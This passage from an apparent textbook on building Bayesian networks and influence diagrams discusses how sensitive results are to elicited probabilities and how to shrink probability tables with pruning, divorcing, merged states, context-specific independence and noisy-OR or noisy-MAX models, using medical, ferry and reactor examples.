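The width of the experts' interval for a probability matters as much as the slope. In an invented example from Coupé and colleagues, a cancer patient's probability of falling into a coma rises by 0.12 percentage points for each point added to the probability of high serum calcium in patients whose cancer has spread. It rises by only 0.03 points for each point added to the probability of a brain tumour in the same patients. But the experts are fairly sure of the calcium probability (75–85%) and very unsure of the tumour probability (5–50%). Across these intervals, the probability of coma changes by 1.2 points for calcium and 1.35 for the tumour, so the tumour probability is the better one to refine, despite its smaller slope.

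An analyst can decide whether a refinement is worth its cost by calculating its value in the same way as for a medical test. Suppose the physician thinks that $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. The average is still 0.20, so she treats patients with the symptom. If she could learn the exact value first, she would treat nobody when it was above 0.211. This would gain her 0.089 on average, so further elicitation of $b$ could be worth at most that much to her.

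Coupé (2000), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*, tested three sets of probabilities in a network for children born with a hole between the two lower chambers of the heart. The network had 38 variables and 1,298 probabilities. Fixed relationships and impossible combinations settled 560 of these, which left 738 to estimate. A senior cardiologist supplied the first set in about 25 hours. A researcher with no medical training, who had helped to draw the graph, made the second in seven hours from remarks such as "rare" and "common". The third set was uninformative, with all of a variable's states equally likely.

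Coupé used one-way analyses on five typical patients to rank the variables by the influence of their entries. She then replaced the poorer numbers with the cardiologist's, one variable at a time, and compared the results on the records of 36 real patients. The network predicted whether at least twice the normal amount of blood was flowing through the lungs and whether the resistance of the blood vessels there was normal. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the predictions made with all the cardiologist's numbers, before and after she replaced the numbers for six variables.

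| Starting numbers | Blood flow, before | Blood flow, after | Resistance, before | Resistance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 29 | 9 | 52 | 3 |
| Non-expert's | 13 | 10 | 39 | 44 |

Refinement worked well for the uninformative numbers. It did little for the non-expert's numbers and made one of the two predictions slightly worse. Coupé had no explanation for this. Some of the non-expert's errors may have cancelled each other out until only a few of them were corrected.

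The test better supports another part of the argument. For each of the five typical patients, between 70% and 88% of the 738 estimates had no influence on the prediction, except where fixed constraints had already settled the prediction. The ranking of variables was also roughly the same whichever set of numbers Coupé started from, so an analyst can find most of the influential variables before she has good estimates. But influences that had to pass through several nodes did not show up with the uninformative set, so the first estimates should reflect some knowledge.

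Coupé measured agreement with the cardiologist, whose own accuracy is unknown. She also took the replacement numbers from the full set he had already supplied, so the experiment does not show how many of his 25 hours the procedure would have saved.

### Experiments with noisy and rounded numbers

The best-known evidence that rough probabilities can be good enough comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately made a network's probabilities less accurate. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013, first presented in 1996), Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues used three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. Each network had three kinds of probability: how common a disease is, how likely the disease is to cause a finding (the link), and how likely the finding is to occur without any of the causes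 in the network (the leak).

They added random noise to the base-10 logarithm of the odds, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. This keeps every noisy probability between 0 and 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. At the lowest level, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 80% becomes 98% or 29%. They made ten noisy copies for each combination of network, kind of probability and level of noise, for a total of 273 networks including the three originals. They ran the networks on simulated patients, 291,200 runs in total, and recorded the average probability that each network gave to the true state of each disease.

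Henrion and colleagues found that more noise always made the diagnoses worse, but by surprisingly little. Noise in the links worsened them most, making the networks more likely to miss a disease that was present. Noise in the leaks made the networks more likely to diagnose a disease that was absent. Noise in the leaks and the disease rates made the diagnoses sharply worse only at the highest noise level, where most of the noisy probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

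They give two explanations. First, the correct probabilities were often close to 0 or 100%, where noise changes them little. With all the test results entered, the undamaged networks gave the truth an average probability of 97.8%. Second, their scoring method lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. A network that always puts the probability of disease at 70% gives the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A noisy network that puts it at 100% half the time and 40% the other half also scores 0.58.

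This second explanation weakens the result. Henrion and colleagues argue that noise that doesn't harm the diagnosis shouldn't harm the decision either, but the two networks in their example lead to different decisions. A doctor who treats when the probability is above 50% would treat every patient with the first network and only half of them with the second. The Brier score, which penalises this kind of noise, is 0.21 for the first network and 0.30 for the second, where lower is better. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their own score also doesn't reward reporting the probabilities one believes. A network that gave 100% every time would score 0.70, better than the network with the correct probabilities.

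They list other limits. They tested the networks on diagnosis, and predictions may be more sensitive to errors in the probabilities. Almost all their probability tables followed the noisy-OR, which assumes each disease acts independently. The noise they added was random, whereas experts' errors often lean in one direction.

Agnieszka Oniśko and Marek Druzdzel later studied rounding, a milder distortion of the probabilities. They rounded the probabilities in Hepar II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders, and in six smaller medical networks to coarser and coarser scales. Diagnostic accuracy hardly fell as long as no probability was rounded to zero.

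### Small errors near 0 and 1

The exception for zeros has a mathematical explanation. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a study from 2002, proved a limit on the damage that a single wrong entry can do. If the entry belongs to a yes-or-no node, then

$$|\ln O'(y)-\ln O(y)|\le|\ln O'(x)-\ln O(x)|,$$

where $O(x)$ and $O'(x)$ are the odds of the entry before and after the change, and $O(y)$ and $O'(y)$ are the odds of any probability computed from the network. In other words, the odds of the answer can change by no larger a factor than the odds of the entry. Nothing else about the network makes a difference to this limit.

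When the physician's $b$ goes from 20% to 25%, its odds rise from 1/4 to 1/3, a factor of 4/3. The odds of the state given the symptom can therefore fall by at most that factor, which would lower the probability from 48.9% to 41.8%. The probability actually falls to 43.4%.

An error of one percentage point changes the odds much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by 1.04, while going from 1% to 2% doubles them, which is enough to move an answer from 50% to 67%. In one of Chan and Darwiche's examples, people are reported to be leaving a building but there is no sign of smoke, and their network gives a 50% chance that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. Raising the general probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% raises that chance to 65%, and so does lowering the probability of a false report from 1% to 0.47%.

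There is no limit when an entry changes to or from zero. Suppose one event has a probability of 0.1% and another, unrelated event 99.9%, and someone learns that either both happened or neither did. The two possibilities are equally likely, at 50% each. If the analyst had rounded 0.1% to 0, the probability that both happened would be 0 instead of 50%. Some of the zeros in the oesophagus model may stand for similarly small chances.

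How exact an entry needs to be also depends on how close the answer is to 0 or 100%. Suppose an analyst wants a guarantee that an answer will stay within five percentage points of its present value. If the answer is 90%, an entry of 10% can be anywhere between 6.5% and 15%. If the answer is 60%, the same entry has to be between 8.3% and 12%. Chan and Darwiche suggest that the noisy networks did so well because most of their answers were near 0 or 100%. Decisions tend to be hardest when the answer is nearer the middle, where the entries need to be more exact.

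van der Gaag and Renooij found such cases in the oesophagus network when they entered the data of 156 real patients. For each entry, they calculated how far it could move before the most likely stage of the cancer changed. For one patient, the critical entry was the 5% chance that a CT scan wrongly shows the cancer invading the middle of the chest when it has invaded no organ. If the true figure was lower by just 0.2 percentage points, the most likely stage was no longer IIA, and the patient might have received a different treatment. No specialist can judge a probability that finely.

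The slope of the curve was a poor guide to when the most likely stage would change. For another patient, one entry had a steep slope but could rise from 2% to 17% before the most likely stage changed. For a third, an entry had a shallow slope, but the most likely stage changed if the entry fell from 20% to 10%.

Van der Gaag and Renooij conclude that sensitivity varies from one application to another, contrary to earlier suggestions that networks are generally insensitive. Their evidence shows that small errors can change the output of a real medical network, but not that the changes are harmful. When an error of 0.2 points is enough to change the most likely stage, two stages must have been almost equally likely. Choosing the wrong one could still be harmful if the doctor treats the chosen stage as certain. An influence diagram avoids treating one stage as certain because it weights the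 consequences of every stage by that stage's probability.

### Doing without numbers

If exact numbers matter so little, an analyst might do without them. Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, described in 1990, keep the graph but replace each probability table with signs. An arrow from A to B has a plus sign if, whatever the states of B's other parents, higher values of A make higher values of B more likely, and a minus sign if they make higher values of B less likely. In Coupé's heart network, more blood flowing through the hole makes more severe heart failure more likely, so the arrow from blood flow to heart failure has a plus sign. Her team got 24 plus signs and five minus signs from the cardiologist and used them as constraints on the probabilities.

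Signs multiply along a chain, so two pluses make a plus, and a plus and a minus make a minus. The physician's chain has a plus from the disease to the state and another from the state to the symptom, so the disease makes the symptom more likely. Because influences of this kind work in both directions, the symptom also makes the disease more likely, and neither conclusion requires numerical probabilities.

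The method fails when two paths have opposite signs. Suppose a drug prevents blood clots but causes bleeding, and either can lead to a stroke. The path through clots has a minus and the path through bleeding has a plus, so the overall sign is unknown. If the drug prevents four strokes from clots in every 100 patients and causes two from bleeding, it prevents more strokes than it causes. If the figures were reversed, it would cause more than it prevents, but the signs on the paths would be the same. An unknown sign also makes the signs further along the path unknown.

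Most decisions worth analysing involve a conflict of this kind, because an option with only advantages needs no analysis. Even without a conflict between paths, the physician can't decide whether to treat from signs alone. The sign is positive whether the symptom raises the probability of the state to 43% or 49%, but she should treat only at 49%.

Orders of magnitude are a compromise between signs and ordinary probabilities. In an earlier experiment on diagnosing faults in a machine, Henrion and his collaborators found that orders of magnitude worked about as well as ordinary probabilities when faults were rare.

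### Several errors at once, and errors in the graph

One-way analysis varies one probability at a time, but experts make errors in several at once. If the physician's $a$ is really 0.68 rather than 0.70, or her $b$ is really 0.206 rather than 0.20, she should still treat patients with the symptom. If both are wrong by these amounts, she should treat nobody. When all five of her probabilities are wrong in the unfavourable direction, errors of 1.5% of each value are enough to change the advice (0.70 would become 0.6895, for example). If only one is wrong, the error must be at least 5% of its value to change the advice.

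This change in the advice leaves her only 0.004 worse off, so joint errors are not always very harmful. They are more serious when they are large and have a common cause. A physician who overrates the symptom as a sign of the state is likely to put $a$ too high and $b$ too low. If the true values are 0.65 and 0.25, treating patients with the symptom leaves her 0.24 worse off than treating nobody, which is five times what she thought the symptom was worth.

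A two-way analysis can reveal such combinations by varying two entries together. But the oesophagus network's 932 entries form more than 430,000 pairs, and Coupé and colleagues warn that results for three or more entries at once are often hard to interpret. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, instead start with a result that an expert thinks is wrong. They show how to find the change to several entries that would correct it while disturbing the rest of the network as little as possible.

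An analyst can study all the errors together by having a computer draw a random value for every entry from its plausible range, solve the diagram, and repeat this thousands of times. Coupé calls this an uncertainty analysis. It shows how often the recommendation changes, and the analyst can also record how much is lost when it does. But the analyst needs a range for every entry and has to decide which errors are likely to occur together. If the computer draws each value independently, it will rarely simulate a physician who overrates the symptom in both rows of the table.

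None of these methods can find a missing arrow, because they all take the graph as given. Shenoy's graph has no arrow from the disease to the symptom. Suppose that the symptom in fact occurs in only 50% of patients who have both the disease and the state, and in 82% of those with the state alone. The average for patients with the state is still 70%, so all five of the physician's numbers are exactly right. The symptom now tends to pick out patients who gain less from treatment. Treating those who have it changes the expected utility by

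$$0.080\times0.50\times10+0.135\times0.82\times4-0.890=-0.047,$$

and she should treat nobody. She could check her five numbers against thousands of patients without discovering the mistake.

Henrion and colleagues conclude from their experiments and related studies that getting the diseases, findings and connections right matters much more than getting precise probabilities. The noise experiments are weak evidence for this, because the simulated patients and the three tested networks all came from the same full network, so the connections were never wrong. The physician's example gives a better reason, which is that an analyst can vary a doubtful number to see how much it matters, but only if her graph contains it.

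## Changing the graph so that less has to be asked

Before questioning an expert, an analyst can reduce the number of questions by changing the graph or the form of its tables. Every such change relies on an assumption about the world that may be false.

### Removing an arrow

Pruning means deleting an arrow. If the parent has $s$ states, the child's table shrinks to $1/s$ of its size, so removing one of ten yes-or-no parents saves 512 of 1,024 numbers. Each remaining question also has one fewer condition. An analyst who deletes an arrow assumes that the parent makes no difference to the child once the other parents are known. The two may still be related by another route, as the disease and the symptom are in Shenoy's example.

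If an arrow is left out where a dependence exists, the expert has to average over the missing parent. Without the arrow from disease to honey bee abundance, the pollinator experts would have had to give a single probability instead of the two they gave, 77% with good varroa control and 27% without it. If 60% of beekeepers controlled the mite, that single figure should be 57%. But the 60% would not appear in the model, and the 57% would be out of date once a better treatment reached the market.

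Drury and colleagues advise pruning a parent only when it has notably little influence. They think experts can rank parents by influence without much difficulty, and several methods of filling in tables require such a ranking anyway. But experts probably rank parents with ordinary conditions in mind, and a parent that seldom matters can still be decisive in a rare combination.

### Routing parents through a new node

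Divorcing keeps all the parents but connects some of them through a new intermediate node. For example, a ferry company might want the probability that it will cancel the morning crossing, given six yes-or-no parents: high wind, fog, ice in the harbour, a radar fault, an engine fault and a missing crew member. The cancellation node's table needs $2^6=64$ numbers. The analyst could add one node for bad weather, with the first three as its parents, and another for trouble on board, with the last three. Each new node needs eight numbers, and the cancellation node, which now has two parents, needs four, so the total is 8 + 8 + 4 = 20.

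This graph implies that once the company knows the weather is bad, it does not matter whether the cause is wind or fog. Suppose an experienced captain gives these chances of cancellation, with nothing else wrong:

| | Radar working | Radar broken |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and clear | 1% | 10% |
| Fog only | 20% | 90% |
| Wind only | 60% | 65% |

No choice of the 20 numbers can reproduce this table. To fit the first column, the chance that fog counts as "bad weather" has to lie between the chances for calm and for wind, but to fit the second, the chance for wind has to lie between those for calm and for fog. The weather group's only output is a yes or no, but the captain needs to know which kind of bad weather it is.

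One remedy is to give the weather node three states: fair, poor visibility and rough sea. That raises the total to 16 + 8 + 6 = 30 numbers, still less than half of 64. Another is to regroup the parents, putting fog and the radar fault under a node for whether the crew can see well enough to sail. Drury and colleagues recommend grouping the parents that interact most, because they say a model cannot represent interactions between parents that have been separated. This is slightly too strong, since the last table can still make the combined effect of bad weather and trouble on board worse than their separate effects would suggest, though it can't represent an interaction specific to fog and a broken radar.

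The two new nodes in the ferry graph are probabilistic, so the captain has to supply 16 numbers for them. If the analyst instead defines bad weather as at least one of wind, fog and ice, and defines trouble on board in the same way, both nodes become deterministic and need no numbers. The captain then supplies only four numbers, but the 64 combinations share four distributions, so fog alone has the same effect as fog, wind and ice together. In an example from Drury and colleagues, anxiety has four parents and a table of 24 numbers. Combining high blood pressure and sleeping more than nine hours in a node that is "yes" only when both are present cuts this to eight. They also had to reduce sleep from three states to two, because this logical rule needs yes-or-no inputs.

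A probabilistic node allows exceptions, but the captain has to be able to judge it. "The harbour master has closed the port to small boats" would pass the clarity test, unlike "bad weather", and there might be records of it.

Divorcing suits quantities that add up. In an example from Bielza and colleagues, the cost node has five treatment decisions as parents and needs 972 numbers. They add the treatments one at a time, with new nodes for the cost of the first two, the first three and the first four. The table for the first two treatments needs 36 numbers, and the tables for the other two new nodes and the original cost node need 60 each, for a total of 216. Since adding a treatment cannot lower the total cost, half of the numbers in each of the last three tables are unnecessary, which leaves 126. Bielza and colleagues report that SRI's formal interview procedure can take half an hour per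 number. At that rate, the three versions would take 486, 108 and 63 hours.

The rule that costs never fall is harmless, but the chain of subtotals loses some information. Each subtotal has only five levels, from very low to very high, and a patient who has barely reached "medium" looks the same at the next step as one who is nearly at "high". For a model of jaundice in newborn babies, Bielza and Gómez combined divorcing and constraints with the noisy-OR, a rule that assumes independent causes, and cut the number of probabilities by 77%.

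### Merging states

Merging some of a quantity's states, the opposite of dividing it more finely, leaves fewer probabilities to elicit. *Building and Eliciting Node Probability Tables*, a chapter of the textbook with the water-level example, has a version of that example's table with 1,250 entries. Merging ten levels of rainfall into four cuts the table to 500 entries. Removing a parent with five states then cuts it to 100, and finally merging five water levels into three, at both the start and the end of the day, cuts it to 36.

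An analyst who merges a parent's states assumes that the child has the same probabilities in each of them. In the 36-entry table, if the water is low in the morning, the chance that it will be high by evening is 40% after 2–5 mm of rain and 80% after more than 5 mm. Merging these two levels would require a single figure for both.

Merging can also destroy a conditional independence elsewhere in the graph. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, gives an example from Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Necrotizing lymphadenitis has two forms. In Kikuchi's form, dead tissue may be absent and large numbers of plasma cells never occur. In the other form, dead tissue is always present and large numbers of plasma cells sometimes occur. So a lymph node with no dead tissue and many plasma cells cannot have either form.

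Suppose the two forms are equally common, 20% of Kikuchi cases have no dead tissue, and 40% of cases of the other form have many plasma cells. In the merged disease, these percentages fall to 10% and 20%. A program that treats the two findings as conditionally independent will calculate that they occur together in 2% of cases, when the true figure is zero.

Analysts can merge whole nodes as well. Pathfinder describes the nucleoli, small bodies inside a cell's nucleus, by their number, size and position. With three states each, these features have 27 combinations, but Heckerman's merged node needed only five, because the others were impossible or made no difference to the diagnosis.

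### Merging rows

Some parents matter only in certain circumstances. A closed railway line makes a train late whatever else goes wrong, so an expert needs to give only 513 of the 1,024 rows in that earlier example. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first presented in 1996, define this kind of independence. X is independent of Y in a context $c$, a particular state of some other variables, if

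$$P(X\mid c,Y)=P(X\mid c)$$

for every state of Y that is possible in that context. Ordinary conditional independence has to hold in all contexts, so a missing arrow cannot represent this weaker claim.

Boutilier and colleagues replace the table with a tree. The first question is whether the line is closed. If it is, the branch ends in a single distribution. If not, the tree goes on to the other faults. They argue that experts find trees natural because each branch reads like a rule. By 1996, two commercial programs, one from Microsoft and one from Knowledge Industries, had a feature for entering such tables. Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that he started Knowledge Industries with fellow researchers from Stanford.

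A tree can still list the same distribution at the ends of several branches. *A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence* (2020) describes decision graphs, which merge these ends so that an expert has to supply the distribution only once.

Smith, Holtzman and Matheson (1993), in *Structuring Conditional Relationships in Influence Diagrams*, added trees to influence diagrams to handle asymmetric problems. Bielza and Shenoy (1999), in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, apply this method to an electricity company that can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or neither. The company may first pay \$1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components. The test result can be bad, good, excellent or, if the company skips the test, "no result". Its parents are the decision to test and how the reactor would perform (no failure, a limited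 accident or a major one). An ordinary table has six rows and needs three numbers in each, or 18 in total. In the tree, the branch without a test leads only to "no result" and needs no numbers. The branch with a test has three rows and needs two numbers in each, because "no result" is impossible there, so the tree needs six in total.

A drawback of the method is that the analyst may have to enter the same fact in more than one tree. An untested reactor has no test result, and because this also affects the company's options when it decides what to build, she has to enter it in that tree too. Bielza and Shenoy point out that she may do unnecessary work if she forgets, and that she could delete a possible case from one tree by mistake.

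### Similarity networks

Heckerman developed a way of merging rows because Pathfinder's expert could not answer some of his questions. The program covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 findings. When Heckerman asked whether one finding changed the probability of another in patients with a given disease, the expert sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together. In those cases, each of the two findings helped him tell apart the diseases in a different small group, and he never confused one group with the other.

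To build a similarity network, the expert draws a line between any two diseases that doctors are likely to confuse, making sure the lines connect all the diseases. For each line, the expert draws a small graph of the findings that help to distinguish that pair, and the computer combines the small graphs into one large one. Leaving a finding out of a pair's graph means that it is equally likely in both diseases, so they share one distribution for it. In Heckerman's example of five causes of a sore throat, a muffled voice helps only to distinguish an abscess beside the tonsil from an infection of the tonsil, so the expert gives two distributions for the voice instead of five.

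The network does not capture equal rows for diseases that no line joins. For example, spots on the palate are equally unlikely in glandular fever, viral sore throat and an abscess, but no line joins any two of them. Heckerman therefore added partitions. Before giving any numbers for a finding, the expert sorts the diseases into sets so that the finding is equally likely for every disease in a set, and then gives one distribution per set. In an ordinary graph, a partition is a deterministic intermediate node with one state for each set. It works like divorcing, except that the node has as many states as the expert thinks necessary.

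Without partitions, the fourth version of Pathfinder would have needed 74,854 free numbers. With them, it needed 13,736, which took 39 hours to elicit, including about four hours of sorting. At the same rate, the full tables would have taken more than 200 hours. Drawing the graph took another 35 hours. Heckerman's proof that the small graphs combine correctly assumes that no probability is zero, but Pathfinder had many zeros, so the expert spent more than eight hours checking the result by hand, which he called "quite painful".

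The previous version had no arrows between findings. It needed 16,620 numbers and took about as long to fill in as the new one. Heckerman compared the two versions on 53 patients. Without knowing which was which, the expert rated how well each version's diagnosis matched his own beliefs, and gave the old one an average of 8.0 out of 10 and the new one 8.9. The ratings show that the simpler graph misrepresented what he believed, but they are weak evidence about accuracy because they measure agreement with the person who supplied the numbers.

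### Adding nodes that experts can think about

Some changes make a graph larger. In *Knowledge Maps* (1989), Howard uses influence diagrams to collect the scattered information in people's heads. The analyst adds a node because the expert can think about it, even if the decision does not depend on it, and a computer later removes the node by calculation.

Shenoy's physician, for example, might not know how often patients with the disease have the symptom, but the computer can calculate this from her numbers for the pathological state: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 60%. For patients without the disease, the same method gives 27.5%. If nothing else depended on the state, the computer could then delete it from the graph and keep the two results. The physician has supplied four numbers to obtain two, which makes sense only if the four are easier to judge.

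Heckerman has some evidence that this can help. For the older version of Pathfinder, the expert judged directly how the cytoplasm of large cells would look in each disease. For the newer version, he first judged which type of large cell would predominate, and then how the cytoplasm would look for each type. The newer version's diagnoses scored at least 1.5 points higher for 12 patients, and Heckerman attributed five of these improvements partly to more detailed questions of this kind.

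Howard also proposed redundant maps for cases in which the questions the expert is most comfortable answering do not fit any valid order of arrows. The analyst goes through these maps repeatedly with the expert. Analysts widely adopted knowledge maps on the basis of experience. Browne, Curley and Benson (1997) noted in *Evoking Information in Probability Assessment* that nobody had reported an empirical test of knowledge maps, and set out to provide one.

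### What a cut does to the value of information

An analyst who checks only how far a change to the graph moves the probabilities can miss its effect on the decision. If the physician removes the arrow from the pathological state to the symptom, she needs one probability for the symptom instead of two, and setting it to 30.75% preserves the symptom's overall frequency exactly. But in the model, the symptom then gives no information about the patient's condition. The best policy is to treat nobody, and the value of seeing the symptom falls from 0.048 to zero.

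Pruning the arrow from the disease to the state does the same damage, but the damage is harder to notice because the disease, the state and the symptom all remain as common as before, and the symptom is still as good a sign of the state. However, patients with the state are no longer more likely to have the disease. This matters because patients with both gain most from treatment. For a patient with the symptom, the expected utility is now 5.38 with treatment and 5.53 without it, so observing the symptom again has no value.

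The physician loses little because the symptom was worth little, but the electricity company has more at stake. By the figures in Bielza and Shenoy's example, a conventional reactor has an expected profit of \$7.76 billion and an advanced one \$5.50 billion. If the company tests the advanced design first and builds it only after an excellent result, it can expect \$9.13 billion, or \$8.13 billion after paying for the test. If the analyst prunes the arrow from the reactor's performance to the test result, the test looks useless, so the company will skip it and give up \$370 million in expected profit.

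Merging two test results can do just as much harm. Combining "good" and "excellent" would again make the test look useless, even though the regulator allows the advanced reactor after either. After the merged result, the advanced reactor's expected profit is \$6.91 billion, which is less than the conventional one's, so no result would change the decision. Merging "bad" and "good" does no harm, since the company builds the conventional reactor after either.

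Removing an arrow can also make information look more valuable than it is. In the earlier example, where the arrow from the disease to the symptom was missing, observing the symptom was worth nothing, but its value calculated from the physician's diagram was 0.048.

The analyst can guard against these mistakes by solving the diagram with rough numbers before and after a change. She should compare the recommended policy and the value of each test or observation, as well as the probabilities. To do this, she has to guess a few numbers for rows she may later delete.

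### Convenient questions and tired experts

Bielza and colleagues warn that removing an arrow to simplify the graph can misrepresent the decision. A purist might go further and say that how hard a question is for the expert should not affect the graph, because fog is more dangerous to a ferry with a broken radar whether or not the captain has time to fill in 64 rows of a probability table.

A full table filled in by a tired captain is also an approximation. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues note in *Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks* that boredom and fatigue are enough to make an expert's standards drift during the work. Heckerman saw similar inconsistency in Pathfinder's expert, who believed that the amount of dead tissue depended on how aggressive a disease was. For the older version, the expert assessed each disease separately and gave slightly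 different numbers for equally aggressive diseases. The program treated these differences as evidence for one disease over another. With partitions, he gave one answer for each level of aggressiveness, which removed the false evidence.

This argument is good for merging rows that the expert believes to be equal, because the shorter table is also closer to what he thinks. It is weaker for removing an arrow that he believes in, or for combining three kinds of weather into one yes-or-no variable. A tired expert's errors vary from row to row and may partly cancel out, and a sensitivity analysis can find the rows where they matter, but a false claim in the graph biases the answer in the same direction whenever the same circumstances arise.

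The analyst can test such a claim by asking a few questions from the full table, choosing those where the claim is most likely to fail. She might ask the captain about fog with a broken radar, then ask again a week later. If his two answers are close to each other but far from the smaller graph's figure, the graph is wrong.

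## Assuming independent causes, and how the structural shortcuts compare

An analyst who wants to keep every arrow can still shrink a table by assuming a rule for how the parents combine. The best-known rule, the noisy-OR, applies to a yes-or-no effect with yes-or-no causes and needs one number per cause. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1961, and Pearl included it in his 1988 book on Bayesian networks. Large diagnostic programs such as Quick Medical Reference relied on it because a symptom can have dozens of possible causes.

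### One number per cause

The lecture slides *Canonical Models* use the example of a car that does not start because of its battery, dirty connectors or a short circuit caused by water. Suppose worn spark plugs are a fourth possible cause. A mechanic judges the strength of each cause, which is the probability that it would keep the car from starting by itself: 80% for the battery, 60% for the connectors, 50% for the water and 30% for the plugs.

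A car with only a bad battery starts 20% of the time, and a car with only water in the wiring starts 50% of the time. A car with both faults starts only if neither stops it. If the faults act independently, this happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases, and the car fails to start in the other 90%.

The car might also have a fault that nobody listed, such as an empty tank. The leak is the probability that something unlisted stops the engine, say 5%. The chance that the car does not start is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.905. In general, with leak $p_L$ and strengths $p_i$,

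$$P(\text{effect})=1-(1-p_L)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-p_i).$$

The full table has 16 rows, and the mechanic's five numbers are enough to compute all of them. Some of the rows are:

| Faults present | Chance that the car does not start |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Water | 52.5% |
| Battery | 81% |
| Battery and water | 90.5% |
| Battery, connectors and water | 96.2% |
| All four | 97.3% |

With ten causes, the rule needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The questions are also easier, because the mechanic never has to imagine a car with more than one fault. An eleventh cause would add one question under the rule, but 1,024 rows to the full table.

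The faults themselves can be dependent. Damp weather can cause both dirty connectors and a short circuit, and the analyst can show this with arrows elsewhere in the graph. The assumption is that when two faults are both present, whether one would stop the engine is independent of whether the other would. An extra cause therefore never makes the effect less likely, and it adds less when other causes are already present. Water raises the probability by 47.5 percentage points in a sound car, but only 9.5 points in a car with a bad battery.

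Most software expands the expert's few numbers into the full table before solving the network, so the shortcut reduces the expert's work but not the computation. Renooij and van der Gaag (2019), in *The Hidden Elegance of Causal Interaction Models*, replace the full table with a chain of small tables that bring in one cause at a time. For ten causes without a leak, the chain has 38 numbers, of which ten are the strengths and 28 are zeros and ones. Each strength appears in only one small table, so an analyst can revise it in one place.

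### Two ways to ask about a cause

Henrion, who ran the experiments with noisy probabilities, introduced the leak in the 1980s. It creates an ambiguity in the questions. The analyst can ask how often a car does not start when it has a bad battery and none of the other three listed faults. The answer, 81%, includes the cars that an unlisted fault would have stopped anyway. This is Henrion's version. In the version of Francisco Javier Díez, the analyst asks how often the battery would stop the engine if nothing else could, and the answer is 80%. If $q_i$ is the answer to Henrion's question and $p_i$ the answer to Díez's, then

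$$1-q_i=(1-p_L)(1-p_i).$$

Kaemingk (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian networks of the noisy-OR model and its generalisations*, uses the rule that goes with the first question. It divides the leak out of every answer before multiplying:

$$P(\text{effect})=1-(1-p_L)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_L}.$$

Confusing the two versions makes little difference when the leak is small. If the mechanic's 80% and 50% were answers to Henrion's question, the car with both faults would fail to start 89.5% of the time instead of 90.5%. With a leak of 40%, the same answers would give 83% under Henrion's version and 94% under the other.

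Henrion's question is easier to answer from experience, because a mechanic sees real cars and, as Kaemingk points out, cannot separate the effect of one fault from spontaneous failure. Heckerman, quoted by Renooij and van der Gaag, made the related argument that people judge observable quantities more easily, and presumably more reliably, than hidden mechanisms. Díez's numbers are easier to maintain. If the analyst later adds the empty tank to the graph as a fifth cause, the leak probability falls but the other strengths stay the same, whereas all the answers to Henrion's question change. A sensible compromise is to ask experts Henrion's question and convert their answers to Díez's numbers before storing them.

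Henrion's question also provides a check. If an expert's answer for a cause is lower than the leak probability, the expert believes that the cause makes the effect less likely, which no strength between 0 and 1 can represent.

### Effects with several levels, and other rules

The noisy-MAX, which Díez and Sampath Srinivas developed in 1993, extends the noisy-OR to effects with ordered levels. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the overall effect is the highest of these levels. Suppose fog causes a long ferry delay 30% of the time, a short delay 50% and no delay 20%. An engine fault causes a long delay 40% of the time, a short one 40% and none 20%. When both occur, the chance of no delay is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The chance of at most a short delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so the chance of a short delay is 42% − 4% = 38% and the chance of a long one is 58%.

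Assuming independent causes can greatly reduce the number of probabilities experts must supply. The treatment cost node of Bielza and colleagues needs 972 numbers when specified in full. If one of the three options for each of its five treatments is to do nothing, a noisy-MAX needs four numbers for each of the other ten options, or 40 in total. But the noisy-MAX would be the wrong rule for this node because costs add up. Two medium bills can make a high total, while under the noisy-MAX the total would never exceed the larger bill.

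Both rules belong to a class that Heckerman described in 1993 as causal independence and later authors call independence of causal influences. Each parent $x_i$ acts on a hidden mechanism $m_i$ of its own, and a fixed function $f$ turns the states of the mechanisms into the state of the child:

$$P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{m:\,f(m)=y}\ \prod_i P(m_i\mid x_i).$$

For the noisy-OR, $f$ is "at least one", and a mechanism is always off when its cause is absent. For the noisy-AND, $f$ is "all of them", which suits an effect that needs several conditions at once. In the general form, a yes-or-no child needs one number for every state of every parent, so one with ten yes-or-no parents needs 20. The analyst also has to choose $f$, and four yes-or-no mechanisms allow 65,536 functions. An expert will probably recognise "at least one" or "all of them", but not most of the others.

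A looser version replaces the fixed function with an average, so the probability of each state is the share of mechanisms in that state. According to *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, researchers have used this version to predict menstrual cycles, where data are scarce.

### Causes that interact

The ferry captain's figures from the earlier example include both a good fit and a bad one. From his chances of cancellation with nothing wrong (1%), fog alone (20%), wind alone (60%) and a broken radar alone (10%), the leaky noisy-OR computes the two combinations:

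| | Noisy-OR | Captain |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and broken radar | 64% | 65% |
| Fog and broken radar | 27% | 90% |

The rule works for wind and a broken radar because they stop the ferry for separate reasons, but it cannot represent the interaction between fog and a broken radar.

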